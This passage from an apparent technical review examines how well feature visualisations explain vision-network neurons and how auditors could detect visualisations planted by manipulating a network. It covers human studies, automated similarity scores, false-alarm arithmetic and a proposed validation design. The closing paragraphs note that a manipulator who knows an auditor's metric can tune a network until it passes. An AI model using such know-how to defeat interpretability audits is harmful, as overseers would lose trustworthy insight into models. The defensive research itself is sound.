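So a single visualisation was a poor guide even in a network that nobody had manipulated. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that the researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones. Borowski and colleagues stress that they designed the task to maximise performance, using new photographs from the extremes of the channel's activation range, so performance on ordinary photographs would probably be lower.

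Photographs that strongly activate a channel may differ from others in many ways, so a person can pick them out without knowing which difference matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore took two copies of the same strongly activating photograph and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes and the visualisation shows this, they should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

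The experiment recruited 323 people online and assigned each to one kind of image. Those shown synthetic images chose correctly about 67% of the time, and those shown natural images, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the important patch scored 66% to 67%. People shown none of these images still scored 60%. The simple rule of choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area. The visualisations therefore added only about four percentage points to what someone could achieve by looking for the main object.

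People also often disagreed with one another. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was at most 0.40 in every comparison. If people choose each option equally often, a kappa of 0.40 means two people give the same answer 70% of the time. Those who saw synthetic images agreed relatively little, perhaps because such images are less familiar.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) repeated the occlusion test for MACO, a newer visualisation method, with 191 participants. One of the four groups saw no visualisations. This control is essential because without it, a score of 60% could be mistaken for a modest success.

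In the largest of these experiments, people again chose between two photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks, with 30 people judging each unit. Natural images helped people more than feature visualisations did in every network where they tested both, including one trained to resist adversarial examples, although its visualisations were more helpful than those of the ordinary version. With natural images, people scored about 80%, but this fell sharply when the photographs to choose between came from less extreme parts of the ranking.

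None of these networks were manipulated, so the results describe how well unmanipulated visualisations work. They also suggest how to test a suspect one. If a wolf spider neuron's visualisation shows a Dalmatian, people who rely on it should predict the neuron's activation no better than people who see no visualisation.

### Replacing the person with a metric

Testing every neuron in this way would be far too expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's experiment cost at least $12,000 and covered only 767 units. The automated score that Zimmermann and colleagues built with DreamSim gives a metric the same task. Let $q^+$ be the new photograph that activates the unit strongly and $q^-$ the one that activates it weakly. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the images illustrating strong and weak activation, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between a photograph and a set of illustrations. Then

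$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability and $\alpha$ controls how confident the score is. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over its tasks.

The published value of $\alpha$ does not seem to reproduce the reported scores. Both the final paper and its workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), give it as 0.16. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the square bracket is at most 4, and multiplying that by 0.16 gives a probability of no more than 0.65. The reported scores go up to 0.99, so the software presumably divides by 0.16 instead or uses similarities on another scale.

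A planted visualisation need not bring the score down to 0.5. Suppose, with invented similarities and division by 0.16, that the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.5 to $E^+$ and 0.3 to $E^-$, while the other photograph has 0.3 and 0.4. The bracket is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3, and $p$ is 0.87. Now suppose planted pictures replace those in $E^+$ and have nothing in common with either photograph, so that both photographs have a similarity of 0.3 to them. The bracket falls to 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1, but $p$ is still 0.65, because the weakly activating illustrations are enough to rule out the wrong photograph some of the time, as they were for people in the experiment by Colin and colleagues.

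Zimmermann and colleagues tested the score on new data by computing it for units that nobody had yet judged. In each of two networks, GoogLeNet (another name for Inception-V1) and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The 236 people who then did the forced-choice task found the high-scoring units easiest and the low-scoring ones hardest, with random units in between. Across the new units, the score correlated with human performance at 0.85. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with existing data, because they computed the scores before collecting the human judgements.

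The choice of metric matters for single units but hardly at all for averages over whole networks.

| Metric inside the score | Correlation with people, single units | Correlation with people, network averages |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | about 0.99 |
| LPIPS | 0.50 | about 0.98 |

All of these used photographs as illustrations. The correlation of 0.95 for network averages with feature visualisations is weak evidence that DreamSim can judge one neuron's visualisation, because even LPIPS does well on averages while doing badly on single units.

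A low score is also ambiguous. The 42 lowest-scoring units in ResNet-50 averaged 0.59 when illustrated with genuine photographs, which is lower than the planted example above. A checker could look for neurons that score well with photographs but badly with visualisations. But unmanipulated visualisations usually score lower than photographs too, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that how well people understood a unit from one kind of image did not generally predict how well they understood it from the other. A checker therefore needs to measure the gap for unmanipulated visualisations before treating a large gap as suspicious.

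High scores need checking as well. In an untrained network, whose units haven't learned anything, the score was above chance, apparently because many units responded to colour. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns of a similar problem with written explanations of features in language models, where shortcuts in the evaluation data can inflate automated scores. A simple control for visualisations is to swap in another neuron's pictures. If the score barely falls, it depends on something other than what the visualisation shows.

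### A validation design

Testing whether a distance can detect unfaithful visualisations requires examples already known to be faithful or unfaithful, and a count of how many are misclassified. The following design is a proposal, not a published protocol.

1. Collect trained networks of several architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers.
2. For each, obtain copies with known manipulations, using several target images and more than one method. Add untouched copies and copies that have had harmless further training on ordinary photographs.
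3. Label each neuron's visualisation as faithful or unfaithful from the neuron's responses to real images, without using the distance under test.
4. Set aside some neurons, some target images and at least one whole architecture for the final test.
5. Choose the metric, the number of runs and the threshold on the remaining data, write them down, and don't change them.
6. Run the final test once. Report the share of unfaithful visualisations detected and the share of faithful ones flagged, separately for each architecture and each kind of control.

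The harmlessly retrained copies matter because any further training may change a visualisation slightly. A distance that only detects change would separate manipulated networks from untouched ones perfectly, but it would also flag every network updated for ordinary reasons.

The labels in step 3 can't simply record whether someone manipulated the neuron, because some manipulations fail and others change the neuron's function along with its visualisation. Neurons whose function changed only partly should form a separate group, because they have no clear correct label.

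Neurons in one network share its training and its quirks, so a threshold that works for unseen neurons in the same ResNet-50 may fail on a vision transformer. The held-out architecture tests for this failure, which holding out individual neurons is not enough to detect.

Fixing the threshold before seeing the data prevents choosing one that makes the metric look better than it is. For the ten ResNet-50 neurons in which Bareeva and colleagues planted a Dalmatian, a CLIP similarity of 0.61 perfectly separates the averages before and after manipulation, but such a threshold is easy to find afterwards. Ten neurons without a false alarm are also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 26%, ten untouched neurons would still all pass about 5% of the time, so the experiment can't rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence.

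To rule out a false-alarm rate above 1%, a study needs to test 299 untouched neurons without a single false alarm, or 2,995 to rule out a rate above 0.1%. These numbers assume independent neurons, so a real study would need more, spread over many networks. Averages before and after manipulation, like those of Bareeva and colleagues, can't replace a count of false alarms. The human and automated tests by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues don't provide that count either, because they measure how well people or metrics predict activations, not how often they catch a manipulation.

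### False alarms when alterations are rare

Suppose an auditor examines 100,000 neurons, of which 1 in 1,000 has a planted visualisation. The test detects 90% of the planted ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The auditor finds 90 of the 100 planted visualisations but also wrongly flags 4,995 of the other 99,900 neurons. Only 1.8% of the 5,085 flagged neurons have a planted visualisation. These numbers are invented, but the result holds for any test with the same error rates when the same proportion of neurons has planted visualisations.

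In general, if $b$ is the share of altered neurons, $t$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{t\,b}{t\,b+a\,(1-b)}$$

When $b$ is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on $a$. The auditor can lower $a$ with a stricter threshold, but this also lowers $t$. The table shows this trade-off, assuming the distances of planted and honest visualisations follow bell curves of equal width.

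| False-alarm rate | Planted visualisations found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 73 | 999 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 100 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 21 | 10 | 68% |

All four rows describe the same test with different thresholds. Its AUROC is 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen planted visualisation gets a more suspicious value than a randomly chosen honest one 98% of the time. Reporting only the AUROC would hide that no row combines a high detection rate with mostly correct flags.

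The test is still useful for deciding where to look. The 5,085 flagged neurons include 90 planted visualisations, whereas a random sample of the same size would include about five on average. The auditor could then run a second check on the flagged neurons, such as examining photographs from across each neuron's ranking. If the second check also detects 90% of planted visualisations and wrongly flags 5% of other neurons, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test, 81 planted visualisations and about 250 false alarms remain, so about a quarter of the remaining flags are correct. The mistakes probably overlap, though, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can fail both checks without any manipulation.

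The rate of alterations also depends on the situation. If the auditor suspects a particular neuron and thinks the odds of manipulation are even, a flag from the first test raises the probability to about 95%. The same flag means very little in a search through a whole network. If a manipulator has altered an entire layer, the auditor can use the total number of flags as evidence. A layer of 1,000 untouched neurons should produce about 50 false alarms, so 900 flags would be hard to explain by chance.

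### Tuning and scoring with the same metric

An experimenter who tries several versions of a manipulation and keeps the one with the lowest LPIPS distance to the target shouldn't report that same distance as the result. Suppose ten versions are equally good, with a true average distance of 0.60, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the ten measurements will be about 0.57 on average, an apparent improvement of 0.03 that comes only from selection. Measuring the chosen version again on fresh runs of the gradient ascent removes this bias.

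Fresh runs don't help if the tuning has exploited a weakness of the metric. If LPIPS misses a difference that people notice, searching for a low LPIPS distance favours pictures with that difference, and measuring again with LPIPS will miss it too. *CLPIPS* describes the same risk when people use a metric to refine images, since the score may improve while the visible likeness gets worse. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that optimising networks for their own metric could produce high scores without making the networks easier to understand.

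The bias affects defences too. If a researcher tunes the gradient ascent to minimise the LPIPS distance to the original visualisations, that distance will overstate how much of the original picture has returned. The final measurement should come from a metric that wasn't used in the tuning and has a different kind of backbone, and from forced choices by people who don't know which pictures came from which network.

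A manipulator who knows which metric and threshold an auditor uses can keep adjusting a network until it passes. A detection rate measured on manipulations that ignored the metric will be too high for this kind of manipulator. A validation study should therefore report separate detection rates for manipulators who knew the metric and for those who didn't.
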